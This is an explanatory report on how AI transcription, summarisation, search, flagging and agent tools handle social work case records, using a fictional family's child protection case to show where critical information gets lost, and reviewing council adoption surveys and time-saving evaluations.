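# AI tools for managing social work caseloads: summaries, flags and missed critical information

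## What must a caseworker keep track of, and what are AI tools asked to do?

Social services look into reports that a child or an adult may be at risk, and they arrange help for people who cannot manage without it. The child, adult or family a service works with is its client. One professional, the caseworker, is responsible for each client's case. The caseworker visits the client, talks to schools and doctors, decides with a manager what should happen next, and writes it all down. The notes, assessments, plans, letters and reports from this work make up the case record.

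Services now use artificial intelligence (AI) both to write the case record and to read it. In November 2026 the British government published the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), non-statutory guidance for England that covers work with children and adults. The accompanying announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026), lists several uses for AI: transcribing and summarising case notes, translating, searching complex case histories and identifying gaps in support.

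### One family's case

Joanne Whitlock, a fictional mother in an English town, has a seven-year-old son, Callum, and a baby, Isla. Isla's father, Dean, lives with them. One Monday in January, Callum's teacher notices a bruise on his upper arm, and Callum tells her that Dean grabbed him. The school phones the council and sends a written form. This is the referral, a report of concern that the council must decide whether to act on.

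A duty worker logs the call and looks for earlier contacts with the family. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Hertfordshire County Council (23 008 214)* says that within one working day the council must decide whether the child needs immediate protection, should have an assessment as a child in need, or may be suffering significant harm. Deciding which referrals or cases get attention first is called triage. The duty worker records her reasoning in a few lines, and whoever handles the next referral about Callum will start from them.

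She judges that Callum may be suffering significant harm, so the council holds a strategy discussion with the police and the health service. The three share the legal lead on safeguarding, as the children's charity NSPCC explains. The police report two call-outs to the address in the past year. The next day the caseworker, Ruth Garside, visits. Her note records Callum's account in his own words and Joanne's, which is quite different. Joanne says that he fell off a trampoline and that Dean has moved out anyway.

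Ruth then writes an assessment, drawing on the school, the family doctor and the health visitor (a nurse who sees babies at home). According to Child Law Advice's *Child protection referral assessments and outcomes*, it should analyse what the children need and how serious any risk of harm is. Torbay Council's *Visiting timescales at a glance* allows 45 working days for it. Ruth also gets the family to agree a safety plan under which Dean will not stay the night and Joanne's mother will come at weekends. A local procedures page, *Assessment process*, requires a child protection conference within 15 days of the strategy discussion, so the conference may have to rely on her unfinished assessment.

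The conference brings the professionals and the parents together. According to another procedures page, *Child protection conferences*, it appoints a lead social worker, picks the core group of practitioners and relatives who will carry out the plan, and agrees an outline plan with actions and dates. For the Whitlocks, the plan is that Dean lives elsewhere, Joanne attends a course on domestic abuse and the health visitor follows Isla's weight. The core group works from this plan for months. Other teams need it too, because under the government's *The Families First Partnership (FFP) Programme Guide* (2026), new multi-agency child protection teams lead the decisions from the strategy discussion until the plan closes, and inform any decision to begin the steps that come before court.

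Ruth writes a note for each visit. In June, halfway through a long note about football and a lost reading book, she records Callum saying that Dean does breakfast. In July, the health visitor sends a letter about Isla's weight and adds in the last line that Dean opened the door at eight in the morning. Joanne still tells Ruth that Dean has gone. In September, Ruth takes another job, and Owen Pell inherits the case with a review conference due in October.

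Those two remarks about Dean are critical information, meaning facts that would change a decision about a client's safety, care or rights if the caseworker knew them. Owen finds both. The conference extends the plan, Dean completes a programme of his own, and in February the council closes the case with a closing summary. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same test for closure at a large Canadian agency, where the safety threats must have ended and the family must have improved on the terms of the latest plan. If the school phones again next year, a duty worker who has never heard of the Whitlocks will open the closing summary first.

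### Why the record outgrows its reader

Thirteen months of this leave about 120 case notes, which is realistic. Moon and colleagues obtained 52,748 notes on 720 families whose cases the Canadian agency had closed by June 2025, an average of 73 per family. In a sample of 100 cases, the average note ran to about 250 words, so an average family's notes come to some 18,000 words. For the longest quarter of cases, those open for 388 days or more, the sample averages about 124 notes and 30,000 words per case. A caseworker with fifteen average families would have roughly 275,000 words of notes to know, in addition to the plans. These figures come from one agency, and others may write more or less.

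Few caseworkers have time for that. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for England's Department for Education, cites a survey of 350 social workers who reported working an average of 45 hours a week, including 29 at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with families. The survey was part of a professional association's campaign against paperwork, so the figures are best treated as rough. Still, someone who spends most of the week writing has little time left to read what colleagues wrote.

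Case records are hard to search because of their format and wording as well as their length. A database can sort records by Callum's date of birth, which has its own field, but Dean's breakfasts are mentioned in the middle of a paragraph. Research in Practice found that case notes are often long and descriptive despite guidance to keep them concise and analytical, and that important information gets lost as a result. Agencies also use different terms for the same person. The police log a "male at address", the school writes "stepdad" and the health visitor writes "father", so a search for "Dean" finds none of these entries.

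The entries also contradict each other. The record contains both Joanne's statement that Dean has left and the health visitor's sighting of him at the door, each dated and attributed. A reader has to judge who was in a position to know and who had a reason to hide the truth. Ruth could have done that partly from memory, but Owen cannot. Handovers like his are common enough. In a 2023 survey of more than 1,200 social workers across the United Kingdom, almost two-thirds of respondents had noticed experienced colleagues leaving in the previous year.

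A new caseworker probably can't rely on the family's plan alone, and the plan is the poorest guide in the longest cases, which have the most notes to read. Moon and colleagues read some 6,000 notes by hand and marked those that related to the activities in the plan. In cases lasting up to 387 days, roughly half the notes did. In the longest cases, the share fell in the second half of the case because new problems had overtaken the plan. For example, a parent under house arrest cannot make the visits that the plan is meant to improve.

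Caseworkers have an older tool for this problem, the chronology, which is a dated list of the significant events in a case. It lets a reader see a pattern over time, but someone has to read the notes to compile it, and it will omit anything that person overlooks.

### Five uses of AI

Suppliers sell these tools under many names. Research in Practice sorts them by technology into transcription, generated documents, automation, virtual assistants and custom-built applications. Sorting them by what they do to the case record is more useful for safety.

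| Use | In the Whitlock case | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Writing up a conversation | Software records Ruth's June visit and drafts the case note. | Creates a new entry |
| Summarising an existing record | In September Owen asks for two pages on everything in the file so far, before he meets Joanne. | Only reads, unless he saves the summary |
| Answering questions about a record | Owen types "Where is Dean living?" and gets a short answer. | Only reads, unless he copies the answer into a document |
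| Flagging or scoring | Software marks the health visitor's letter as a possible breach of the plan. | Reads old entries and attaches an alert or a number |
| Acting as an agent | Told to prepare the October review, software searches the record, drafts the report and creates a task to chase the police. | Reads, and creates new entries |

A mistake is harder to correct when a tool writes the record than when it only reads it. If Owen's summary lacks the line about the door, the health visitor's letter is still in the file and a more careful reader can find it. But if the software leaves Callum's breakfast remark out of its draft of the June visit, Ruth approves the draft, and the council deletes the recording, no record of the remark remains, so every later summary, search and flag will miss it.

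An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out several steps. It can do both kinds of damage in a single run, because it reads old entries and then acts on its interpretation of them. In September 2025, Research in Practice reported that users found agents unreliable and their results unpredictable. The models have changed a good deal since then, so this finding may not apply to the agents a council could buy now.

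Question-answering tools have been trialled for longer. North Yorkshire's "cognitive search" takes a question in everyday language and returns a summary drawn from case notes, reports and other documents. Other products may look similar but not use client records. North Yorkshire's "Policy buddy" answers questions about legislation and guidance, and Peterborough's "Hey Geraldine", which the Department of Health and Social Care praises in its announcement, shares the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. These assistants can give bad advice, but they can't leave out facts about a client like Callum because they hold no client records.

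Tools also differ in how they connect to the record. techUK, the trade body whose members include suppliers of these systems, distinguishes AI embedded in the case management system from standalone tools added on top. An embedded tool can in principle reach the whole file, while a standalone one works on whatever the caseworker gives it. techUK also describes most current uses, including summaries and transcription, as low-risk support. That is a supplier's description, and it reflects how simple the tasks look more than the harm an error could do. If the people at the October conference read a two-page summary instead of the file, the summary is the only record they have during the meeting.

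### Naming and counting the errors

Most of the tools in the table run on a large language model, an AI model that produces text by predicting what is likely to follow the text it receives. These models make three kinds of errors, which require different checks.

A fabrication is a statement that nothing in the source supports. Owen's summary might include "Joanne completed the course in May" when no note mentions it. The more common word is hallucination, which CELCIS's *AI Glossary for Children's Social Care* explains as a confident wrong answer that sounds correct. The terms differ slightly because a fabrication can turn out to be true. Joanne may have finished in May, but Owen would still be telling a conference something he cannot trace to the notes.

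An inference is an interpretation that the tool adds. Joanne said, "He's gone, I've told you." If the draft note reads "Joanne was evasive about Dean", the software has added a judgement that neither Joanne nor Ruth expressed. Ruth might well think Joanne was evasive, but she would then have to write that as her own view and defend it.

An omission is information in the source that the output should contain but does not. A two-page summary of eight months' records has to drop nearly everything, including details that don't matter, so somebody must judge what does. Trained people find that hard. Moon and colleagues describe a family whose plan called for a mediator between the separated parents. The caseworker reluctantly did the mediating herself, and it took discussion with the agency's staff to settle whether her notes about it counted as work on the plan.

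Tools that sort may produce flags or risk scores. A flag is an alert that a note, case or referral may contain something needing attention. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a specific event is for a client, such as a child's removal from home within two years. It usually comes from a statistical model rather than a language model.

Recall and precision measure how well flags work. Suppose that in February, before the council closes the case, Owen runs flagging software over all 120 Whitlock notes, 10 of which contain critical information. The software flags 12 notes, and 8 of those flags are correct. Recall is the share of important items that the tool finds, in this case 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of the tool's flags that are correct, in this case 8 out of 12, or 67%. It is easy to improve one by making the other worse. A useless tool that flagged all 120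 notes would have perfect recall but a precision of 8%.

A supplier might prefer to quote accuracy, the share of all notes the tool sorted correctly, which is 95% in this example. But a tool that never flagged anything would score 92%. When the facts that matter are rare, accuracy mostly measures how well a tool leaves irrelevant notes unflagged.

Owen also has to do much more work to find the notes the software missed than to find its false alarms. He can go through the 12 flags in perhaps half an hour and throw out the 4 false alarms. To find the 2 missed notes, he has to read all 108 of the others, which is the job he wanted the software to do for him. In summaries, too, omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Owen may miss a false statement if it is plausible, but it is on the page for him to check. A summary without the health visitor's last line reads just as smoothly as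 one with it, so he can find the omission only by reading the letter.

Whether a caseworker notices that a fact is missing depends on what she already knows. Ruth, checking a draft record of a visit she made that afternoon, may remember the breakfast remark and see that it is missing. Owen, reading a summary in his first week on the case, has never met Callum. Some tools provide source links, which connect each statement in a summary to the passage it is based on. Owen can use them to check everything the summary contains, but not to find facts the software left out.

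## How does the software produce a summary, a flag or an action?

A recording tool goes through six steps between Callum's remark about breakfast and the case note in his file: recording, recognising the words, working out who spoke, drafting, editing and filing. The remark can get lost or changed at any step.

### Writing up a visit

The first omissions happen before any AI runs. Ruth starts the recording and leaves her phone on the kitchen table, where the microphone picks up whoever is near it. It misses what Callum says in the garden, a man's boots in the hall, and the look Callum gives his mother before he answers. Those details reach the record only if Ruth says them aloud or types them in later.

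Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text. It cuts the audio into very short slices and calculates which words are most likely, given the sounds and the neighbouring words. The neighbouring words help in a noisy kitchen, but they also mean that the software tends to turn an unclear sound into a plausible word instead of leaving a gap. "Dean does breakfast" might become "then does breakfast", which loses the person's name. Research in Practice found that transcription tools work best in English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German, and poorly with less common languages, strong accents and technical terms. These errors probably affect some families more than others.

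Next, the software works out who spoke. It measures the features of each voice, groups the stretches of speech that sound alike and labels the groups Speaker 1, Speaker 2 and so on. Ruth or the language model then matches the labels to names. The software has little to measure when replies are short or people talk over each other. If it attributes Callum's remark to Joanne, the transcript presents a child's disclosure as a mother's admission, even if every word is correct.

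A language model writes the draft note from the labelled transcript, a template and some instructions. The council largely controls the template. *Access Social Care Conference 2026* (West-Robinson, 2026) describes a product from the supplier Access that builds the headings within seconds from an existing Word form the organisation uploads. Those headings influence what the model keeps. If they are "Education", "Health" and "Actions", the model may leave out a remark about who makes breakfast because it has no obvious place. If a heading would otherwise be empty, the model may fill it with made-up information.

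The model can also add inferences at this step. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) gathered views from suppliers, sector bodies and a meeting of 54 people from councils. They worried that some tools go beyond transcription, and that readers cannot tell what the client said from what the AI inferred or the practitioner concluded. The briefing was not a formal study, so it does not show how often this happens.

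Ruth then edits the draft, using her memory and any notes she took. She may leave an error in, or delete something true because she doesn't remember hearing it.

Finally, the note goes into the case management system under a client, a date and a type of contact. System C's *Councils report up to 40% more assessment capacity without adding headcount* describes a tool called FormFlow that puts its draft directly into Liquidlogic, the supplier's own case management system. Ruth then doesn't have to copy the text across and risk pasting it into the wrong family's file. A wrong date can still put the note out of sequence, and someone reading about Callum may never see a note filed only under Isla.

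Because the errors arise at different steps, one check won't find them all. Lacey's contributors wanted councils to monitor the accuracy of both the transcript and the summary. Comparing the note with the transcript can show that the model dropped the breakfast remark, but someone has to listen to the recording to discover that the speech recognition misheard "Dean", since the transcript has the same mistake. Some newer models write the note directly from audio, which removes a few opportunities for error but may leave no transcript to compare.

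### Reading a long record

By September, when Owen asks for his two pages, the Whitlock file has about 75 case notes. At the Canadian average of 250 words a note, that is roughly 19,000 words, plus letters, forms and police reports.

The software first has to convert all of this to text. Typed notes are text already, but a scanned letter is an image, so a separate program has to recognise the characters in it. Handwriting may come out garbled, the columns of a table may run together, and a child's drawing produces no text. If the health visitor's letter is a scan that the software can't read, no later step can recover the sentence about Dean at the door. Owen will not find out that the letter was missed unless the tool lists the documents it failed to read.

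The software can then search the text for relevant passages, summarise it in stages, or give the whole file to the model at once.

**Searching.** The software splits the record into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When Owen types "Where is Dean living?", the software converts his question in the same way and measures how close it is to each passage. A common measure is the cosine similarity:

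similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the list for the question and p the list for a passage. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for their lengths. A score near 1 means the question and passage are close in meaning, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The software passes the highest-scoring passages, say the top ten, to a language model, which writes the answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

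Searching by meaning can find "stepdad" when Owen types "Dean". It also works on very large collections, and the software can easily link to its sources because it has a list of the passages it used. But it requires a lot of preparation. North Yorkshire's cognitive search reads and indexes every piece of data in the system, and according to Research in Practice it costs far more to set up and run than off-the-shelf products.

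Search can miss important passages because it ranks them by how closely they match the question, not by how much they matter. The passages nearest to "Where is Dean living?" are the many in which Joanne tells Ruth that he has gone. The June passage is mostly about football, so it scores low and may miss the top ten. Owen would then get a confident answer that Dean has moved out, with accurate links to Joanne's statements. Splitting the text into passages can also remove context. If one passage ends with Dean's name and the next begins "He opened the door", the second no longer identifies him. Search also won't find a letter that arrived after the index was last updated.

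Search also works poorly for general summaries, because "tell me everything important" gives the software nothing specific to match. A tool may instead run a standard list of questions about health, school, housing and so on, but it then leaves out anything those questions don't cover.

To **summarise in stages**, the software divides the file into batches, has the model summarise each one, and then has it summarise the summaries. For the Whitlocks, it might reduce each of the eight months to 200 words, 1,600 in total, and then cut those to an 800-word report. Every note that converted properly passes through the model at least once, which search does not guarantee. The method also works with models that accept only short inputs, and the software has only one new batch to process when a month ends.

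But the model cuts the most when it has the least context. In this example, the monthly summaries keep about one word in twelve, while the final step keeps one in two. When the model summarises June, it has no access to July's records. Dean making breakfast looks like a domestic detail, and Dean answering the door in July looks like a minor detail in a letter about a baby's weight. Together they contradict Joanne's statement that Dean has left, but the model can connect them only if the monthly summaries keep both. A monthly summary may also shorten "Joanne says Dean has left" to "Dean has left", and the final step can't restore the attribution.

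Some tools instead keep a running summary and revise it as each new note comes in. This preserves the order of events, but each revision adds to the risk of losing an early fact.

Many current models accept inputs much longer than 19,000 words, so the software can give the model the entire Whitlock record. The model then has the June remark, the July letter and Joanne's denials together and can produce a sentence that connects them. This is the only one of the three methods that doesn't discard part of the text before the final summary.

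Giving the model the whole file costs more per request, because the model processes all of it every time unless the supplier stores some of the work. Models can also use a long input unevenly and miss a detail that is plainly there. The summary is still only 800 words long, so the model has to leave things out, and when it leaves out the wrong thing, the failure is harder to trace than it is with search. An engineer can check whether a search gave the model the July letter, but when the model had the whole file, there may be no record of why the summary doesn't mention the letter.

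Having the software read the whole file looks like the best choice for a single family, where a council can afford it, because so much depends on comparing entries. Search makes more sense for a quick question or for a collection too big to read at once. Many products may combine the two methods. Owen can't tell from the two pages on his screen which method produced them.

### Turning notes into flags

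Suppose Ruth's manager wants an alert whenever a note suggests that Dean is back in the house. The oldest method is a keyword rule. CELCIS explains an algorithm as a set of rules that a computer follows, and a keyword rule is one of the simplest kinds. This one could flag any note that contains "Dean" and also "stayed", "slept" or "overnight". Anyone can read the rule and see why it flagged a note. But it will raise a false alarm for "Dean has not stayed overnight" and miss "Dean does breakfast", because "breakfast" isn't on the list.

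A trained classifier learns from examples instead. People read a large number of old notes and mark each one as a concern or not, much as Moon and colleagues marked theirs by hand. The software then finds which features of the text go with a concern and gives each a weight. In a simple classifier, it adds up the weights for a new note and converts the total, s, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

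Suppose the starting value is −3, the word "bruise" adds 2.1 and "police" adds 1.3. A note with both words totals 0.4, which gives a probability of about 60%. If "football" subtracts 0.5, the June note totals −3.5, which gives a probability of about 3%. These weights are invented, and modern classifiers use much more than single words, but many still produce a number like this. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the software flags every note above it. A lower threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision.

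A classifier can pick up combinations that no manager would think to write down. It also picks up the habits of the people who marked the examples. If they overlooked indirect signs that a man was living in the house, the classifier will probably overlook such signs too. It may become less accurate when the council changes its forms or how it writes notes, and it can learn little about kinds of harm that rarely appear in the examples.

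The newest method is to give each note to a language model with a question such as "Does this note suggest that Dean has been staying at the family home? Answer yes or no, and quote the sentence." Nobody has to label thousands of notes first, and the question can come from the family's safety plan. The model can infer from a mention of Dean at breakfast that he may have stayed the night. Its answer may change if the question is worded slightly differently, or from one run to the next. The model can also invent the quotation, but ordinary software can catch that by searching the note for the exact words.

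Yes-or-no questions also limit what the software can find. The model answers about one note at a time, so it will miss a concern that appears only when two notes are compared. It answers only the question it is given, so if the manager asks only about Dean, it won't flag Isla's weight. Asking ten questions about each of 75 notes produces 750 answers for one family, so someone will want to keep the list of questions short.

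### How an agent works through a caseload

An agent uses these same methods, but the language model's output also determines the next step. The model is connected to the case record only through an ordinary program, which stores the caseworker's request, a log of the steps so far and a list of tools the model may call, such as "search record", "read calendar" or "create task".

On a Tuesday afternoon, Owen enters the request "Prepare me for tomorrow's visits." The program sends the model the request, the list of tools and an empty log. The model responds with an instruction to read Wednesday's calendar. The program does so, adds the result to the log (four visits, including one to the Whitlocks) and sends everything back to the model, which then calls for a search of the Whitlock record since the last visit. The results show that Ruth asked the police for information in August and that no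 reply is on file, so the model calls for a task to chase the police. This loop of reading, deciding, calling a tool and checking the result repeats until the model outputs that the job is finished. Owen gets a one-page briefing on each family.

Errors can enter at every point in the loop. The model may misread the request and prepare for the wrong day. It may search too narrowly or stop after three families. If the record system times out and returns nothing, the model may treat the empty result as proof that nothing happened. The checking step catches some of these errors, but usually the same model does the checking from the same log, so it will miss any item that never reached the log. On a long job the log can grow too big, and the program may then summarise it, with the same risks as any summary of summaries.

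Other jobs that people suggest for agents vary widely in how much they need one. Listing overdue reviews mainly requires comparing dates. Research in Practice notes that automation works best where the process is well defined, and that it may not involve AI at all. A plain database query can list overdue reviews the same way each time, and its errors typically come from wrong or missing dates in the record. An agent could also read the notes and add the reason for each delay, but it could mistake a cancelled meeting for a completed one.

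Drafting a referral needs more judgement. To refer Joanne to a domestic abuse service, the agent has to find the relevant facts, decide which of them the service needs and put them into its form. If it fabricates or omits something, people outside the council receive the error and can't check it against the file. The agent could also disclose information to the wrong person, which isn't a risk when it writes a summary for Owen. If Joanne had moved to a secret address, a letter copied to Dean could reveal it and put her in danger.

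Ranking which cases to open first is the most ambitious of these jobs. The agent has to compare fifteen families, probably from summaries, flags and recent notes. A fact left out of a summary can no longer raise a family's position. Three weeks without a new note may mean that a family is doing well or that nobody has visited, and an agent that counts recent alerts will treat the two alike.

How much of this a person sees depends on the design. Research in Practice distinguishes a human in the loop, who takes part throughout the process, from a human on the loop, who monitors it and steps in when necessary. If Owen has to approve each task and letter before it goes out, he is in the loop for those actions, but not for the agent's choice of what to search for unless the program shows him that too.

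### Which agents are in use in 2026?

Suppliers have announced and demonstrated more than councils have documented. techUK says AI in children's social care is still at an early, exploratory stage, and the government's November announcement doesn't mention agents.

System C (2026) announced two planned products for Liquidlogic as part of a 12-month programme. InFlow would handle intake and triage, and CaseFlow would help coordinate and summarise cases and identify risk. Fifteen local authority teams in England already use the company's FormFlow, a tool for drafting documents rather than an agent that works across a caseload.

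At its conference in May 2026, Access demonstrated an assistant that is closer to an agent. Working inside Mosaic, the company's case management system, it recorded a change of placement for a child in council care. Users currently have to go through several screens to do this. The assistant guided the user through it in a conversation, asked for confirmation before acting and pointed out what else needed updating. West-Robinson, who writes for Access, names no council that uses the assistant. In August, Appleby-Byrne (2026), in *First in Care*, presented Access as the first provider in social care to build agentic AI directly into its platform. That is the company's own claim, and being first may mean little so far, because many care providers have yet to use any AI, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026).

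Some councils are working on AI agents. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) reports on meetings that brought together hundreds of social workers, managers and data staff between June and October. It lists "task-specific AI agents" among the work going on in local authorities, but doesn't name the councils or describe what their agents do, so some may be pilots and others in regular use.

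The most detailed account of agents in daily use is iTnews' *Relationships Australia SA uses AI agent to assess at-risk clients*. It covers an Australian non-profit that offers family mediation, counselling and programmes for violent men. The organisation sees more than 21,000 clients a year, and they typically wait five to six weeks for an appointment. When a client books, the organisation sends them a survey about risk. An agent compares the answers with 15 years of earlier survey data and, if the risk looks high, prompts a trained staff member to phone the client within hours or a few days. A second agent writes a summary for the practitioner to use at the appointment.

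The first of these may not be much of an agent in the sense used above. As described, it scores a survey and triggers a call, which is a flag with an automatic next step. "Agent" has become a marketing term, and a council would do better to ask what the software can do without a person's approval. The account comes from the organisation's former chief executive, speaking at a conference held by Salesforce, the software's supplier. iTnews gives no figures on how many high-risk clients the screening misses.

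None of these accounts cites an independent evaluation of an agent. System C reports time savings from customers using FormFlow, but these savings don't show whether an agent would choose the right case. Lacey's contributors found that AI in adult social care was evaluated inconsistently, and that time savings were easier to demonstrate than effects on people's lives. Suppliers and American state agencies may have tested agents that these accounts don't cover. On this evidence, though, a council buying an agent in late 2026 would have to rely on demonstrations, suppliers' claims and its own trials.

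### When an agent leaves out a case

If Owen's summary omits Dean, Owen is worse informed, but he still has several ways to discover the omission. He has at least opened the Whitlock case, and he is going to meet Joanne and Callum. He may see the boots in the hall, or read the July letter because Isla's weight worries him.

An agent that ranks Owen's caseload can remove all of those opportunities at once. Suppose it lists five families for him to open this morning and ranks the Whitlocks eleventh. He has no draft about them to correct and no source link to follow. The assistant that Access demonstrated requires confirmation before it acts, which protects against a wrong action but doesn't help here, because the agent proposes nothing about the Whitlocks for Owen to confirm.

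How much harm this does depends on what the agent replaces. At Relationships Australia SA, a client whom the screening misses waits five or six weeks, as everyone did before there was an early call. That client is no worse off unless staff start to treat the lack of a flag as a sign of safety. The agent does more harm if Owen used to look through all fifteen families every Monday and now opens only the ones on the list, because he would have found some of the missing cases himself.

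Cuts in staff could have a similar effect. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reports a proposal for an AI tool, which may not be an agent, to help replace more than 20 jobs being cut at the county council. With fewer staff, a colleague is less likely to happen to open a case the software passed over. Unopened cases also tend to gain no new notes, so nothing in the Whitlocks' file would move them up the list next week.

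## How widely are the tools used, and how much time do they save?

Most English councils now use AI somewhere in their children's services. The best count comes from *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), a survey by the Local Government Association, the councils' national body. The survey ran from 13 November to 14 December 2025. Of the 151 authorities invited, 110 replied, and 87 of those (79%) used AI in children's services. The national figure would be 58% if none of the 41 that didn't reply used AI, and 85% if all of them did. Ofsted, the inspectorate, rated 32% of those 41 "requires improvement", against 15% of the councils that replied, so the two groups may also differ in how they use technology.

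The survey asked about AI use in "any work, tasks or processes", so a council counts as using AI even if only a few managers edit emails with Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant. Copilot comes with standard Microsoft products, and 83 of the 87 councils use it. The figure for Magic Notes is a better guide to casework, because this tool, made by the supplier Beam, records meetings and drafts notes from them, and councils have to buy it separately. In the survey, 46 authorities used it, or 42% of those that replied.

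Only 4 of the 110 authorities had an AI strategy specific to children's services, but another 43 had a strategy for the whole council and 82 had guidance for staff on using AI. A council-wide strategy may contain little about recording a visit to a child.

Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* gives a higher count of 85 councils using Magic Notes, which covers the whole United Kingdom and includes adult services. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) gives the same number of authorities for one transcription tool in 2025. These totals don't show how many staff in each council use the tool. In CELCIS's February 2026 webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, said that his council had trained 1,100 staff to use Magic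 Notes and that about 300 used it regularly. He had made the training compulsory, but using the tool was optional.

Earlier reports gave much lower figures. CYP Now's *Councils use artificial intelligence to improve children's services efficiency* reported that around a third of councils used AI in children's services. The MJ reported three in ten, with more than two in five using it in adult services. Use has probably grown quickly since then, but the surveys may have asked different questions, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of growth. In March 2026 the government opened a call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care*, because it had "limited information" on how practitioners were using the technology.

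Singapore's approach is more centralised. Open Government Products, a government technology team, built a recording and transcription tool called Scribe, and the National Council of Social Service supports its use across the sector. According to Berita Harian's *Pekerja sosial PPIS jimat masa guna AI catat nota sesi kaunseling*, the social service agency PPIS started using Scribe at one family centre in April 2025 and extended it to all its sites in June. A PPIS manager says it has cut paperwork, but the newspaper gives no figure for the reduction. None of these counts covers the United States, where states and counties run child welfare, and the English rate can't be used to estimate use there.

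### The Swindon pilot

The best-known time savings come from adult social care in Swindon, in south-west England. According to Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024), 19 social workers and one support officer used Magic Notes in 184 meetings between April and July 2024. The council reported that administrative time fell by 63%. For Care Act assessments, which establish what support an adult needs, it reported that the average conversation fell from 1.5 hours to 35 minutes and the write-up from 4 hours to 1.5 hours. The Department of Health and Social Care repeated these results in November 2026 but gave the new conversation time as 30 minutes.

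The 63% headline figure is probably the write-up result expressed as a percentage rather than a separate finding, since a fall from 4 hours to 1.5 hours is 62.5%. The starting point is also uncertain, because Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* describes write-ups that used to take "up to four hours", which would make four hours the top of the range. If the typical write-up took three hours, the saving would be 1.5 hours, or 50%.

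Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care* attributes the evaluation, which Beam calls independent, to Swindon council, Beam's partner in the pilot. The council compared times against a baseline and surveyed the practitioners. None of these accounts mentions a comparison group of staff working without the tool over the same months. The 184 meetings work out at about nine per person. They included mental capacity assessments and other conversations, so the averages for Care Act assessments are based on fewer than 184 cases, though none of the accounts gives the number.

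The fall in conversation time is harder to explain than the fall in writing time. A social worker who doesn't have to take notes will pause less, and Morgan said that some of his staff used to lose 30 to 40% of the time in complex meetings to note-taking. But even a 40% cut would only shorten a 90-minute conversation to 54 minutes. The remaining 19 minutes of the reduction may reflect simpler cases, a different way of timing, or social workers asking less. The council presents the tool as a way to give people more attention, yet by its own figures each client got 55 minutes less with a social worker. An efficient conversation might still serve a client well, but the pilot's published results don't show whether it did.

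### Other evaluations

Other councils report savings of similar size. Somerset Council tried Magic Notes with 20 staff in children's services, and practitioners reported saving around 11 hours a week. Dumfries and Galloway reported up to nine hours in its adult protection team. In Coram's *From Insight to Impact 2025* (2025), Kingston council and Beam jointly said the tool saves at least four hours a week. In each case the council, sometimes with the supplier, was reporting on a tool it had chosen.

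Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research body, carried out the closest thing to an outside evaluation. Community Care reports that they analysed usage and feedback from 91 staff in three English councils between April and September 2024, and interviewed 11 of them. Practitioners found that the tool helped their direct work, but they also found inaccuracies and assumptions in its drafts, some of which took a long time to correct.

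Social Care Today, apparently describing the same study, reported that Procter had analysed data on more than 900 recordings and that social workers at a third of UK councils were spending half as long on paperwork. A study of three councils can't show what happened across a third of the UK's councils. Data about recordings also can't show how long a write-up took before the tool arrived, so the halving probably depends on what staff remembered. The claim has spread nonetheless, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* quotes Keir Starmer, as Prime Minister, saying that AI could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork.

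Copilot is the most common tool in the Local Government Association's survey, but the larger evaluations of it come from the civil service, whose staff don't visit families. In *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*, Arzilli, Lynch and Page found that staff at the Department for Work and Pensions saved an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. That is about an hour and a half a week, compared with Somerset's 11 hours. Some of the gap is to be expected, because Copilot and Magic Notes do different jobs and a social worker has more to write up than most civil servants, and the rest may come from how people measured the time saved.

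Saving time on a task doesn't always mean more work gets done. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covered the six months from October 2024. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025), M365 Copilot saved most users time, mainly on writing, but some other tasks took longer. The department found no evidence that productivity had improved.

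Councils focus much more on time than on accuracy. CASCAIDr (2026), a social care legal advice organisation, summarises Ada Lovelace Institute interviews across 17 authorities in England and Scotland. These councils mostly measured hours saved, assessments completed and waiting lists, and some also measured staff wellbeing or the quality of records. The published Swindon results contain no error rate, so a draft produced quickly would have counted as a success even if it left out a client's fall on the stairs.

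### What one assessment saves after checking

The time saved on writing is only a gain if it exceeds the time spent making sure the draft is right. For one assessment:

net saving = time to write it by hand − time to write it with the tool − extra time to check it

Swindon's figures imply a saving of 150 minutes (240 − 90) before any extra checking. The checking times below are assumptions. Reading the draft and correcting it from memory might take 15 minutes. A 35-minute conversation at 150 words a minute produces a transcript of about 5,250 words, which takes 26 minutes to read at 200 words a minute. Comparing the transcript with the draft could bring the total to 45 minutes. Reading the client's case notes would take another 90 minutes if they run to 18,000 words, the average per family in the Canadian study by Moon and colleagues. The last column shows the result for a more modest tool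 that halves a two-hour write-up.

| Draft checked against | Extra checking time (assumed) | Net saving on Swindon's figures | Net saving if the tool saves 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 minutes | 135 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Transcript | 45 minutes | 105 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Transcript and full record | 135 minutes | 15 minutes | 75 minutes lost |

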